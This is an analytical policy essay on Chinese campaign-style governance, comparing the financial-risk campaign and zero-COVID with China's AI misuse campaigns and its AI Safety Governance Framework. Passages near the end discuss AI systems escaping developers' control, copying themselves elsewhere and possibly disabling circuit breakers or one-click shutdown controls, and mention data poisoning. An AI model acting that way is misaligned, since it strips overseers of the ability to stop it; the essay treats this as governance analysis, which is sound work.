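"Bottom-line thinking" only sometimes comes with concrete requirements. In finance it came with a minimum and orders to reduce debt, while Shanghai Jiao Tong University gave its Party groups only a study packet.

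## Campaigns: what a warning from the top makes officials do

Chinese leaders who want officials to do more than repeat a phrase often use campaign-style mobilization, which is concentrated, time-limited action, outside routine work, on a priority set from above. If Xi's worst-case language is mainly a formula for mobilizing officials, his warnings about AI should lead to such campaigns. Campaigns can achieve a lot quickly, but they work much better on some dangers than on others.

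### From mass movements to "special actions"

Mao governed largely through mass campaigns. In 1978 Deng told officials to rely on the masses but to stop launching campaigns, and many scholars concluded that technocrats had replaced the campaigners. The political scientist Elizabeth Perry, in *From Mass Campaigns to Managed Campaigns*, argues that the leadership kept using campaigns but adapted them.

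Her main example is the drive to build a "New Socialist Countryside", which the Party announced in 2005. All of the country's county Party secretaries and magistrates, more than 5,300 people, had to attend week-long training sessions. The city of Xuzhou sent 3,078 work teams to its villages. Perry calls this a "managed campaign". The leadership kept the propaganda, work teams and model villages of Mao's time, but dropped class struggle, borrowed ideas from abroad and allowed more local variation. It also avoided the word "campaign" (*yundong*, 运动), using "activities" and "actions" instead. The internet regulator now calls its drives against AI misuse "special actions" (专项行动).

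The sociologist Xueguang Zhou, in *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*, explains that leaders still need campaigns because orders pass through many levels of a huge bureaucracy, and officials at the bottom know more than their superiors and have reasons to hide bad news. A campaign suspends officials' routines and makes everyone attend to one thing. Leaders turn to it when a crisis overwhelms normal procedures or exposes flaws in them, or when officials carry on as before after a policy change.

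### How a campaign runs

A campaign begins with a signal from the top, such as a speech or a meeting, and heavy propaganda. Zhou considers the propaganda essential because it convinces officials that their superiors are serious. Ministries then turn the signal into targets, such as a list of problems, a number or a deadline. Each level of government passes these targets down to the next. Inspectors or work teams check on progress. Officials close businesses, punish offenders and discipline colleagues, often harshly, to set an example.

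This effort takes a lot of resources, and leaders can lose control of it because some officials use the campaign to settle scores or pursue their own interests. Most campaigns therefore fade. Others recur so often that they become routine, and Zhou argues that this makes them less effective at mobilizing people. Xiang Miao (2024), in *运动式治理* ("Campaign-style governance"), wants campaigns to become routine in a better way, with laws and regular procedures that preserve what they have achieved.

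The 2008 Beijing Olympics were a good test of how long a campaign's results last. The authorities closed factories and restricted traffic to clean the air. *The Promise of Beijing*, by Yuyu Chen, Ginger Zhe Jin, Naresh Kumar and colleagues (2011), studied the official air pollution index from 2000 to 2009 and checked it against satellite measurements of particles in the air, because many people distrusted the index. It found that the air did improve, mostly because of the factory closures and traffic controls. But 60% of the improvement had disappeared by the end of October 2009, about fourteen months after the Games. This shows how quickly results fade when the pressure ends, but it isn't evidence that officials failed, because the authorities had never meant to keep every restriction.

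### What officials are punished for

Chinese officials depend on their superiors' opinion of them, and Zhou points out that few formal rules protect them. They are cautious in normal times, but once they know what their superiors want, they tend to do too much of it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small lender has a 2% chance of collapsing this year and costing its investors 100 million yuan, while its loans are worth 5 million yuan to local businesses. The expected loss is 2 million yuan, so the district is better off if the lender stays open. But an official has an incentive to close it if his superiors would punish him for a collapse and would not reward him for the loans.

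Perry describes a rural example of such over-compliance. To make villages look tidier, Party leaders in Wen county, Henan, sent public officials, teachers and medical staff to pull up crops that people had planted outside their homes and along roads. They threatened to cut off welfare payments to poor villagers who objected.

Officials can also satisfy their superiors only on paper, which the Party calls formalism (*xingshizhuyi*, 形式主义). The leadership has campaigned against formalism for years, but a *People's Daily* article of January 2026 reported that some places were still adding to demands at each level, assessing staff too often and requiring excessive records of work. Some higher offices also passed their responsibilities down to lower ones.

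Concealing problems is more dangerous than producing paperwork, especially when the problems are accidents. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang, 2017) examined a programme that from 2004 gave each province annual ceilings for several kinds of accidental death. Officials risked their promotions if their province exceeded a ceiling. Far fewer reported totals fell just above the ceilings than just below them, which suggests that officials manipulated the figures. The incentives may also have saved lives, since deaths fell further in provinces that set safety incentives for city officials as well.

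Officials may also get caught up in a campaign against a danger that does not exist. Zhou retells the historian Philip Kuhn's account of a sorcery scare in 1768, when rumours spread that travellers were stealing people's souls. Local officials correctly judged that the cases were isolated, but they risked looking foolish if they reported them and being suspected of a cover-up if they did not. The emperor suspected a rebellion and punished officials who seemed to be evading the matter, so the rest abandoned their judgment and hunted for conspirators. By November it was clear there was no evidence of a plot, and the emperor called off the search.

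### The campaign against financial risk

The campaign against financial risk, in which officials popularized the image of the grey rhino, shows what this method can do when the danger is real. In July 2017 Xi told regulators that failing to spot a risk in time was dereliction of duty, and that spotting one without dealing with it was malfeasance. That December the leadership made preventing major risks, especially financial ones, the first of three "critical battles" for the next three years.

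One target was peer-to-peer lending, in which websites matched small investors with borrowers. Some of the sites were frauds. The largest of these, Ezubao, had taken more than 50 billion yuan from about 900,000 people before it collapsed. Regulators had begun a clean-up in 2016 and increasingly pushed sites to close rather than reform. According to the banking regulator, about 5,000 sites were operating at the peak and none by mid-November 2020. The closures ended the risk of new frauds on such sites but did not repay investors, who were still owed more than 800 billion yuan in August 2020, according to Guo Shuqing, the head of the regulator.

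Regulators also reduced shadow banking, which is lending outside the normal rules for banks. By their own broad measure, it fell from about 100 trillion yuan in early 2017 to 84.8 trillion at the end of 2019.

In August 2020 they introduced the "three red lines" for property developers. A developer crossed the first if its liabilities, excluding advance payments from buyers, exceeded 70% of its assets, the second if its net debt exceeded its equity, and the third if it had less cash than short-term debt. Companies that crossed all three could not increase their interest-bearing debt, while those that crossed none could increase it by up to 15% a year.

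Evergrande, one of the largest developers, crossed all three. It had relied on new borrowing and on selling flats before building them, and in mid-2021 it owed about 1.97 trillion yuan (roughly US$300 billion). The rating agency Fitch declared it in default that December. Other developers followed, and in July 2022 buyers at hundreds of stalled projects threatened to stop paying their mortgages. The floor area of new property sold fell by 24% that year. Local governments' income from land sales fell by 23%, which made their debts harder to repay. In November 2022 regulators reversed course with sixteen measures to support the property sector.

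The campaign caused only part of this damage. Evergrande was already fragile, and pandemic restrictions also hurt sales. Without the debt limits, developers might have borrowed more and failed later on a larger scale. China also avoided the systemic banking crisis that Xi had set as the limit. But regulators had concentrated on developers' debt and were slow to respond when the danger moved to families waiting for homes and to local governments.

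The financial campaign also weakens the contrast between worst-case planning and mobilization, because it involved both. It meets most of the five tests: the leadership named a scenario, accepted losses in advance, set numerical triggers and eventually revised the policy. However, officials had a good idea of what a financial crisis looks like and could measure debt.

### The campaigns against AI misuse

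On 30 April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a three-month campaign against the abuse of AI. The lawyer Aaron Wininger, in *China Launches Special Campaign to “Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse of AI”* (2025), translates its list of thirteen problems. The first phase dealt with six, mostly at the source:

- unregistered models and illegal functions, such as apps that "undress" people in photographs
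- the sale of illegal AI tools and lessons in using them
- poor control of training data
- weak security management
- missing labels on AI-generated content
- inadequate safeguards in fields such as medicine and finance

The second phase dealt with misuse of AI: rumours, other false information, pornography, impersonation, large numbers of fake accounts, illegal AI services and harm to children.

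The list includes some real safety work. For example, companies had to assess their own security regularly, and medical chatbots needed checks to stop them from writing prescriptions. But none of the thirteen problems concerns an AI system that its developers cannot control.

In June 2025 the regulator reported results from the campaign's first phase, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). It repeated the campaign in 2026 and added new risks, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026). These included data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data, and security threats from AI agents. The 2026 figures come from the regulator's July and September reports.

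| Phase | Products, websites or apps dealt with | Items removed | Accounts penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | 3,500 | 960,000 | 3,700 |
| 2026, first phase | 14,000 | 6 million | 26,000 |
| 2026, second phase | 2,400 | 5.61 million | 49,000 |

Between the first phases of the two years, the number of products rose fourfold and the number of deleted items rose sixfold. AI misuse may have increased, or officials may have searched harder or counted more kinds of offence. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations or measure how much harm the deletions prevented.

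Local figures from 2025 are another reason for caution. Eight days before the national report, TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that Shanghai had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents. If both reports count the same things, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of the deleted items and over three-quarters of the products in the national report. Large platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili are based in Shanghai, which may explain much of this. If so, the national total mainly reflects where the companies are.

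The second campaign was partly a sign that the first had faded. In 2026 officials were again looking for unregistered models and missing labels, though many of the products were probably new. But some of the work became routine. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) notes that permanent rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

The repeat campaign also went somewhat deeper into the technology. The regulator's July report credits MiniMax, an AI company, with blocking attempts to use its models to write viruses and phishing software. DeepSeek had added checks for malicious samples that could secretly manipulate a model. These defences guard against misuse and sabotage by people, but some of the methods could also help engineers notice a model behaving strangely on its own. The examples the regulator publicized in September, however, were mostly about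 content, including AI parodies of classic novels, faked disaster footage and disturbing videos for children.

### "AI Plus" and the stronger targets

While one part of the government was cleaning up AI, another was promoting its use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread the technology through industry, public services and government, and sent it to every province and ministry. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), as the plan is titled, calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also calls for "security and controllability", but its opening section sets no number or date for them.

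AI Plus has stronger targets than the misuse campaigns. It covers most of the economy and runs for ten years, while the campaigns last a few months each, and the published list for 2025 contains no quotas. The campaigns carry harsher penalties, at least for companies, since regulators can fine an offender or shut down its app. The AI Plus adoption targets are also vague. USSC's *Intelligent everything*, from an Australian research centre, points out that the government has given no guidance on how to measure penetration. Officials who have to reach 70% penetration can therefore choose the definition that makes their province look best.

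The pressure to adopt AI has since increased. In April 2026 the Politburo called for "fully" implementing AI Plus and, in the same sentence, for better AI governance. Earlier documents had used weaker wording such as "deeply". In *“人工智能+”走向规模化落地* ("'AI Plus' moves towards large-scale use"), Huang Xin of the state newspaper *Economic Daily* quotes specialists who interpret the change as a move from trials to nationwide use. Huang summarizes the balance as "development first, safety as the floor" (发展为先、安全为底). This is a journalist's summary rather than an official ranking, but it matches how the government has set its targets.

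Formalism has already appeared in AI Plus. In *“AI+”不是简单做加法* ("'AI Plus' is not simple addition"), a June 2026 commentary in *Science and Technology Daily*, Liu Yuanyuan criticizes "AI for AI's sake". Liu's examples include "AI doctors" that prescribe treatment based on a single symptom, and tools that give school-leavers false or outdated information about universities. Liu blames shallow products and marketing rather than the adoption targets. But an official counting AI services would have reason to include these products, and a hurried official might connect an unreliable system to something more important.

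### Why rare failures fit badly

Campaigns suit problems that officials can see and count, such as unlabelled videos or unlicensed lenders. They are much less suited to the risk that a model might escape its developers' control, because a laboratory with good safeguards and one that has merely been lucky may both report no accidents.

Officials under pressure for results would probably count something else, such as registered models or completed safety forms. These counts can be useful, but a company can complete a form without understanding its own system. Engineers who noticed a model behaving oddly would face much the same choice as the local officials of 1768. If they reported it, they might bring on inspectors and a shutdown over nothing, and they would be safe keeping quiet unless something went badly wrong. Regulators need these early reports most because the reports may describe a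 fault before it causes a disaster.

However, some campaigns start before a disaster. Yang Lixin (2025), in *预防型运动式治理* ("Preventive campaign governance"), describes this type through emergency management in a Hubei county. Officials could use such a campaign to list every large data centre, install equipment for shutting each one down and hold drills. These steps can be seen and counted even when no accident has happened.

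A campaign might even be the only way to get AI safety work done. The introduction to Feng, *Reflections on China's campaign-style environmental governance and the way forward*, notes that campaigns can make up for failures of regular policy, especially when a task such as cutting pollution conflicts with growth targets. AI safety conflicts with adoption targets in the same way, and an official who has to reach 70% adoption by 2027 is unlikely to delay a system for testing unless a superior insists.

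After the inspectors left, officials would still have to pay to maintain and test the equipment, possibly for years without an accident, while AI Plus rewarded them for putting more systems into use.

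## Zero-COVID: the doctrine applied to a new hazard

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese officials spent years paying to prevent a disastrous nationwide wave of infections. Under the zero-COVID policy, they tried to find every outbreak early and stop it from spreading. The disease was new in December 2019, so their response shows how Xi's worst-case doctrine works on an unfamiliar hazard. The policy ended in December 2022, so researchers can compare what officials feared with what happened.

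### Pandemic policy in bottom-line terms

The pandemic is a fair test of the doctrine only if China's leaders themselves described pandemic policy in bottom-line terms. *Xi: Prepare for effects of world's woes* (Mo, 2020), a China Daily article, reports that Xi told the Politburo Standing Committee on 8 April 2020 to keep worst-case scenarios in mind. "Worst-case scenarios" is a common official translation of "bottom-line thinking". But Xi was talking mainly about the spread of the virus abroad and the weak world economy, and he wanted officials to prepare for a long period of outside pressure.

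By 2022 officials were using "bottom line" to mean a limit on the epidemic itself. Hunan Daily (2022) explained in March that the policy did not aim for zero infections, but that officials had to hold the bottom line of no large-scale rebound (守住不出现疫情规模性反弹的底线). Zhuang reported in the South China Morning Post that Ma Xiaowei, the health minister, used the same limit in *Study Times* before that year's Party Congress. Chongqing Daily (2022) described the worst case, warning that a large rebound could overwhelm the medical system, with consequences too terrible to imagine (后果不堪设想).

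Zero-COVID is therefore a fair test of bottom-line thinking, because officials had both a worst case and a minimum to hold. They wrote much less about what they would do if they failed to hold it.

### Wuhan: the delayed warning

By late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan were treating patients for an unexplained pneumonia. On 3 January, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues about an illness resembling SARS. A government expert did not tell the public that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. Wuhan went into lockdown three days later.

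Xi gave his own account of these weeks in a speech on 23 February 2020. He said that at a Standing Committee meeting on 7 January he had set requirements for controlling the outbreak, and that on 20 January he had issued a specific instruction to put people's lives first and stop the spread. The public readout of the 7 January meeting had not mentioned the outbreak. If Xi's account is accurate, the top leadership knew enough to give orders almost two weeks before the public heard that the virus was contagious. If he exaggerated his early role, the warnings had not reached him forcefully enough.

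Either way, the system failed at something Xi had specifically asked for, since his January 2018 list of risks included a major infectious disease like SARS. Even the economist Zhang Jun, who defends zero-COVID in *What Justifies China's Zero-COVID Policy* (2022), concedes that China was ill-prepared for such an outbreak.

### Suppression, and the time it bought

After 23 January the government acted fast. It combined masks, contact tracing, isolation of patients and quarantine of anyone exposed, and locked down places with clusters of cases. Wuhan reopened on 8 April. A joint mission of Chinese and World Health Organization (WHO) experts, cited by China's National Health Commission (2020), estimated that the response had averted hundreds of thousands of cases.

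China could then vaccinate people before most of them were exposed to the virus. *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the pandemic's death toll, reports that a billion people were fully vaccinated by September 2021. The more contagious Delta variant reached over 20 provinces that year, and Hunan Daily reports that officials contained more than 30 clusters, most of them within 14 days.

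Huang and colleagues, in *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, tried to measure the lives saved. They inferred deaths from the volume of online searches for mourning and funeral terms, and estimated that about 1.48 million fewer people died between January 2020 and November 2022 than would have died at the 2018 and 2019 rates.

This measure is indirect, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be imprecise. It compares deaths with those in normal years rather than in an uncontrolled pandemic, so it does not show how many lives zero-COVID saved in total. The 1.48 million would include any fall in deaths from other infections or from traffic, but not most of the people whom COVID-19 would have killed in an early, unvaccinated wave. The true benefit of suppression could therefore be considerably larger.

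### Omicron and the Shanghai lockdown

The Omicron variant spread so easily that the old methods could not contain it without greater disruption. From 1 March to 22 April 2022, China reported more than 500,000 local infections, about 93% of them in Shanghai. The city of 25 million people was locked down for about two months.

On 17 March, as the outbreak grew, Xi had asked the Standing Committee for the greatest effect at the smallest cost. Xinhua's readout of the meeting, *Convening of the Standing Committee of the Political Bureau* (2022), also includes a threat against officials whose neglect of duty let the epidemic get "out of control" (*shikong*, 失控), a term Xi later applied to AI. By mid-April Shanghai residents were struggling to get food, and Xi said control work "cannot be relaxed", according to Gordon's *Xi Jinping says China must maintain zero tolerance for COVID* (2022). At the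 end of the month the Politburo acknowledged the economic cost but kept the policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Political stakes high as Beijing responds to COVID-19 outbreak* (2022).

Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, collected early figures on that cost. Caixin's services activity index fell to 36.2 in April; a reading below 50 means contraction. Home sales at the 100 largest developers were down 58.6% from a year before, though the developers' debt crisis also contributed. An analyst at Soochow Securities estimated that a year of regular mass testing in all large cities could cost more than 1.7 trillion yuan, about 1.5% of GDP.

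The Standing Committee met again on 5 May. According to Sinocism's translation of the readout, the committee said that relaxing controls would inevitably cause large-scale infections, with many serious cases and deaths, because China had many old people and too few medical resources. It told officials to struggle against all words and deeds that "distort, doubt and deny" the policy. Hours earlier Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, had posted that Beijing must either find cheaper methods or tell the public honestly that disruption was unavoidable, but his post soon disappeared.

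### The model of an uncontrolled wave

Five days later, researchers mostly from Fudan University in Shanghai published estimates of the outbreak the leadership feared. *Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China* (Cai, Deng et al., 2022) divides the population by age and vaccination status and simulates how people catch the virus, recover and lose immunity. In its main scenario, 20 infected people arrive on 1 March 2022, and each infected person at first passes the virus to 3.4 others on average. Booster vaccinations continue, but there are no strict controls or antiviral drugs.

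Across 200 runs, the median estimate was about 1.55 million deaths in six months. At the peak, patients would need a million intensive-care beds, 15.6 times as many as China had. Unvaccinated people aged 60 or over accounted for about three-quarters of the projected deaths, and about 52 million people in that age group were not fully vaccinated. If the vaccines worked less well against Omicron than the main scenario assumed, deaths would be about 50% higher.

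Hong Kong's Omicron outbreak had just shown that the danger was real. *A Deep Learning-Enhanced Compartmental Model* gives 9,382 Omicron deaths there by 3 June 2022, compared with 590 on the mainland. At Hong Kong's per-capita death rate, the mainland would have lost roughly 1.8 million people, though this calculation ignores differences in age and vaccination.

Huanqiu reported that on 11 May the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian used the model to defend the policy against criticism from the head of the WHO, citing a finding that giving up zero-COVID could cause more than 1.5 million deaths. But Cai and colleagues had also worked out how China could leave zero-COVID more safely. In their model, vaccinating the remaining older people cut deaths by 61%, from 1.55 million to about 600,000, and giving the best antiviral drug to everyone with symptoms cut them by 89%. Neither measure alone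 kept intensive care within capacity, but the right combination of measures did.

Officials knew they needed a way out of zero-COVID. Huanqiu reported that on 29 April Liang Wannian, who led the health commission's expert group on the epidemic, listed what China would need before it could manage without the policy. His conditions included high vaccination coverage, enough beds, drugs and supplies, a milder virus and a tolerable risk of death. Zero-COVID was meant to give China time to prepare. Liang gave no numbers for these conditions, so nobody could say how close China was to meeting them.

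### Vaccinating people over 80

Official vaccination figures are the best measure of how well China used that time. The table combines figures from Reuters reports (Liu and Galbraith; Liu and Woo) with later ones from the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone and China's State Council's *Vaccination action plan to target elderly* (2022).

| Date | Over-80s with the primary course | Over-80s with a booster |
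|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Slightly above 40% | Not reported |
| March 2022 | 50.7% | 19.7% |
| July 2022 | Not reported | 38% |
| November 2022 | 65.8% | 40% |

Booster coverage roughly doubled between March and July, then barely rose in the four months before the exit from zero-COVID. About a third of people over 80, some 12 million, had still not completed the primary course.

Local officials faced obstacles. Many people in this age group were frail or disabled, and those unlikely to catch the virus had less reason to get vaccinated. The available vaccines were also imperfect. Fung and colleagues cite an estimate that two doses of CoronaVac, one of the main Chinese vaccines, were 55% effective against death among over-80s before Omicron. The government never authorized foreign mRNA vaccines for the general public. But Sinocism pointed out that three doses of Chinese vaccine protected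 well enough against severe illness and death, so the missing doses mattered more than the choice of vaccine.

The state could very likely have done more. Zhao boasted that workers in Tianjin had taken samples from more than ten million people in four and a half hours. Swabs are easier to impose than injections, but officials with that much manpower could have visited 12 million old people at home well before the end of November, when the new action plan called for door-to-door help.

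### The exit of December 2022

As late as 10 October, a commentary in People's Daily asked readers for "confidence and patience" and warned that the newest Omicron strains were no less contagious or harmful than earlier ones. In early November, economists at the investment bank Macquarie expected a transition of six to nine months, Fortune (2022) reported.

The transition took less than four weeks. The government eased the rules slightly on 11 November, and late that month people in several cities protested against the controls. The plan to vaccinate the elderly came out on 29 November and aimed for 90% of people over 80 to have had at least one dose by the end of January, according to Caixin's *China Targets Seniors in Renewed Covid Vaccination Drive* (2022). The government dropped most restrictions on 7 December, almost eight weeks before that deadline.

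The virus then spread much faster than any vaccination drive could reach people. *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China* estimates that infections doubled every 1.6 days in early and mid-December and peaked around 23 December. Roughly nine in ten people caught the virus within a couple of months.

### How many people died

China's disease-control agency confirmed about 81,000 COVID-19 deaths in hospitals between 9 December and 30 January. This count leaves out people who died at home, and the government has not published the national records outsiders would need to check it. Researchers have therefore estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number normally expected.

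Huang and colleagues used online searches again. Xiao, Wang and colleagues counted obituaries at three universities in Beijing and Harbin (*Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, 2023). They found that the obituaries rose and fell with searches for words such as "crematorium", and used the searches to extend the estimate to other provinces. Jha, Brown and colleagues asked 8,004 adults about deaths in their families (*Excess deaths in China during SARS-CoV-2 viral waves in 2022–2023*, 2024). Fung and colleagues also review an estimate by Raphson and Lipsitch, who used academic obituaries and covered only city dwellers. Du, Wang and colleagues simulated infections and counted only deaths from the virus (*Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023*, 2023).

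| Method | Who and when | Estimated deaths | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online searches | All ages, December to February | 0.71 million | Not given in the review |
| Academic obituaries | City dwellers, December and January | 0.92 million | 0.43–1.45 million |
| Family survey | All ages, December and January | 1.35 million | Not given in the review |
| Obituaries and searches | Age 30 and over, December and January | 1.87 million | 0.71–4.43 million |
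| Simulated infections | COVID-19 deaths only, December to February | 1.41 million | 1.14–1.73 million |

Fung and colleagues rate all four national excess-death studies at high risk of bias. The survey of university staff captured only 456 deaths over three years, and university staff are older and better off than most people. Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Huang and colleagues estimate more total deaths than Jha and colleagues do, but they assume that 2.2 million people would have died anyway during their longer study period.

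The best data come from two studies of official death records in Shanghai. In one district, officials registered 20,990 deaths in about eleven weeks, 174% more than the roughly 7,650 researchers would have expected. Xiao and colleagues had estimated an increase of 176% for the whole city without using any Shanghai death records. The two figures cover slightly different ages and dates, and one district cannot validate a national total, but the match suggests that the highest estimate is not absurd.

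A toll between 0.7 and 1.9 million is therefore plausible, about 9 to 23 times the official hospital count. The 1.55 million deaths in the Fudan model fall within that range. The leadership had used a forecast of mass death to justify zero-COVID, and about seven months later it ended the policy in a way that probably led to a death toll close to that forecast.

### What the policy saved

China's leaders accepted very great sacrifices to save lives in the first two years, and that achievement stands despite the exit wave. If the virus had spread freely in 2020, people would have had no vaccines, and doctors would have known little about treating it. Huang and colleagues estimate a net gain of about 767,000 lives after subtracting the deaths in the exit wave.

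Most of the benefit of zero-COVID came from delaying infection until people had vaccines. By the spring of 2022, extending the controls was justified mainly if officials used the time to vaccinate old people and stock drugs, but they made almost no progress on boosters for the over-80s after July. Some people would have died whenever China reopened, but Cai and colleagues' figures suggest that better preparation could have prevented a large share of the deaths.

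### Applying the five tests

Zero-COVID gives a mixed result on the five tests of whether worst-case language guides decisions.

By 2022 officials had an unusually good scenario, which covered who would die, why hospitals would fail and roughly how many deaths to expect. In January 2020 they had only a category, an infectious disease like SARS. Throughout, they seem to have lacked a scenario in which containment failed. Fung and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that Omicron was already spreading nationwide before the exit from zero-COVID. If so, the exit partly meant giving up a policy that had already stopped working, which makes the lack of a fallback plan more serious.

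Severity was clearly part of the case for zero-COVID. Chongqing Daily argued that Omicron killed a smaller share of patients than Delta but more people in total, and that the total was what mattered. In June 2022 Xi said in Wuhan that it was better to hurt the economy a little temporarily than to harm people's lives and health, especially those of old people and children. But according to People's Daily (2022), he added that zero-COVID was also the most economical policy once everything was counted, so he did not present it as a lasting sacrifice.

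A wave of infections was also close to certain if China dropped its controls, so a planner who went by expected value could have supported strict control for much of this period without giving special weight to unlikely disasters. Zero-COVID therefore shows that China's leaders will make large sacrifices to prevent a probable catastrophe, but it provides little evidence of how much they would sacrifice to prevent an improbable one.

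The leadership readily accepted the sacrifices that lockdowns required but prepared badly for the exit from zero-COVID. Even Xinmin Weekly (2022), a Shanghai magazine, repeated the government's admission that some places and people had made short-term sacrifices, in an article defending the policy. The March 2022 readout helps explain why preparation for the exit was worse. In it, the leadership threatened to punish officials who let the epidemic get out of control, but only asked them to raise the vaccination rate. Officials put their effort where failure would end their careers, as they tend to do in campaigns.

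Xinhua reported that Liang defined dynamic zero-COVID, the version of the policy in force from August 2021, as finding outbreaks quickly and cutting off sustained transmission. The policy had a very good trigger for tightening controls, since a single positive test was enough to start the response. The equivalent trigger had failed in Wuhan because the people who saw the first signs could get into trouble for mentioning them. The only triggers for loosening controls were Liang's conditions, which had no numerical thresholds, and the government loosened controls in December 2022 although vaccination of the oldest people was still far from complete.

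Revision is the weakest point. Officials kept adjusting details such as testing and quarantine rules, and could fairly say in May that the facts did not yet favour reopening. But the leadership made it dangerous to discuss when that would change. According to the May readout, the Party's "nature and purpose" determined the policy, so a doctor or economist who questioned it seemed to be questioning the Party. CSIS's *March 17 2022 CCP Politburo Standing Committee meeting* notes that Xi also presented China's record on COVID-19 as proof of the advantages of its political system, which made it harder to change course. The revision eventually came too suddenly for hospitals to prepare.

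On this evidence, Xi's doctrine can lead to very forceful prevention. It did much less to make officials prepare for prevention to fail, although that preparation distinguishes bottom-line thinking from simply holding a limit.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The weeks in Wuhan are the part of the story most like an early AI accident. A few specialists saw something strange, were unsure what it meant, and had reason to fear the reaction if they spoke up. Engineers who saw a model behave oddly might be in the same position. The later neglect of vaccination resembles having strict rules for AI but no plan for a system that breaks them.

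Zero-COVID's main strength would be hard to transfer to AI because it depended on cheap and fairly reliable tests. Doctors could miss infected people who had no symptoms, but mass testing would soon find them. No comparable test can establish whether an AI system would resist human control. Regulators could copy all of zero-COVID's inspections and daily reports and still find nothing wrong until a failure was under way.

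Unlike the virus, AI also has supporters in government, and provinces have targets for spreading its use. This difference is easy to overstate, since the lockdowns did great damage to industries that the leadership valued. But officials could treat that damage as a side effect of fighting the virus. Strict control of AI would restrict the technology they are counting on for growth and for competition with the United States, and companies and ministries that gain from it would argue for exceptions.

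Experience of other outbreaks also made the pandemic easier to take seriously. Officials remembered SARS, and in 2022 they saw Omicron fill Hong Kong's hospitals. With AI, they would have to impose restrictions without having seen another country lose control of it.

Finally, China could recover from its mistakes with COVID. People died because of the delay in Wuhan, but the authorities still had time to suppress the outbreak. After China ended zero-COVID, the wave of infections subsided by February 2023 and people returned to work. Li Wenliang's warning was still useful three weeks after the police reprimanded him for it, but a warning delayed that long might come too late to help if an AI system were permanently escaping human control.

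## What China has done to prepare for severe AI accidents

Chinese officials wrote little about what they would do if zero-COVID failed. Regulators and technical experts have begun to write plans for AI failures, including ways to halt a system that people can no longer control. But AI companies do not have to follow most of what the experts wrote.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The main text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency response centre. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Version 1.0 came out in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the contributors included leading laboratories, universities and companies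 such as Alibaba and Huawei, so the framework is a fair guide to what Chinese specialists in AI policy can agree on.

Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks. It warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to keep sensitive material about them out of training data. It calls this risk a "loss of control" over weapons knowledge, although it is a form of misuse.

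The framework also deals with AI systems that escape human control. The first principle in an appendix requires humans to keep the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations", the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker would presumably stop a system automatically once it crossed a set limit, while one-click control would let an operator stop it at once. Both could work well on a system that runs in one company's data centre, but they would not reach copies that the system had already made elsewhere. Engineers would also have to make sure that the system could not disable these controls.

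In English, "extreme situations" matches the expression Xi used in April 2020, when he asked what would still work if foreign supplies stopped. The framework connects such language with loss of control over AI more directly than Xi's published speeches do, but technical experts made the connection, and it does not show that the leadership thinks about AI the same way. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology whose explainer Sheehan and Singer quote, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. He wrote that it brought existential risks "into policy considerations", including the risk of AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour.

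Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is primarily for Chinese regulators and developers, which makes it better evidence of domestic concern than Xi's speech in Shanghai. The regulator released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, and version 1.0 had led to new technical standards within China. China might still have written the framework mainly for foreigners, as it may have done with the phrase "always under human control". Both versions came with an official English translation, the drafters cite China's 2023 initiative on global AI governance, and a United Nations meeting the week after version 2.0's release would have given that version a foreign audience.

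TC260 had published version 3.0 by 23 September 2026, according to AI Safety in China. Earlier that month, the newsletter reported that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI's biological risks. Attention to these dangers has therefore spread, though unevenly, beyond the experts who wrote the 2025 appendix. A few days after that report, the minister of state security listed six AI risks and did not include loss of control.

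### What is binding

According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Chinese regulator has not rushed to issue new binding law since its generative AI rules and has worked through TC260 instead. The table compares the main measures that could apply to a severe accident.

| Measure | Legal force | Who must act | Consequence of a breach |
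|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Advice | Nobody, though it addresses developers and regulators | None |
| Guidelines on AI emergency response, 2025 | Advice | Nobody, though they set out procedures | None |
| National emergency plan, revised February 2025 | Binding within the government | Ministries and local governments | Superiors can discipline officials |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Law | "The state" | The article sets no penalty |
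| Cybersecurity Law, security duties | Law | Companies that run networks | Fines of up to 10 million yuan |
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Regulation | Providers of services to the public | Penalties, including suspension of the service |

The national emergency plan, which Wagner and Zhou compared with Xi's April 2025 instructions, matters because it gives officials duties before an accident happens. But it is a general plan for the government's response to emergencies of every kind, and it does not specify which tests a laboratory should run or when it should stop training a model.

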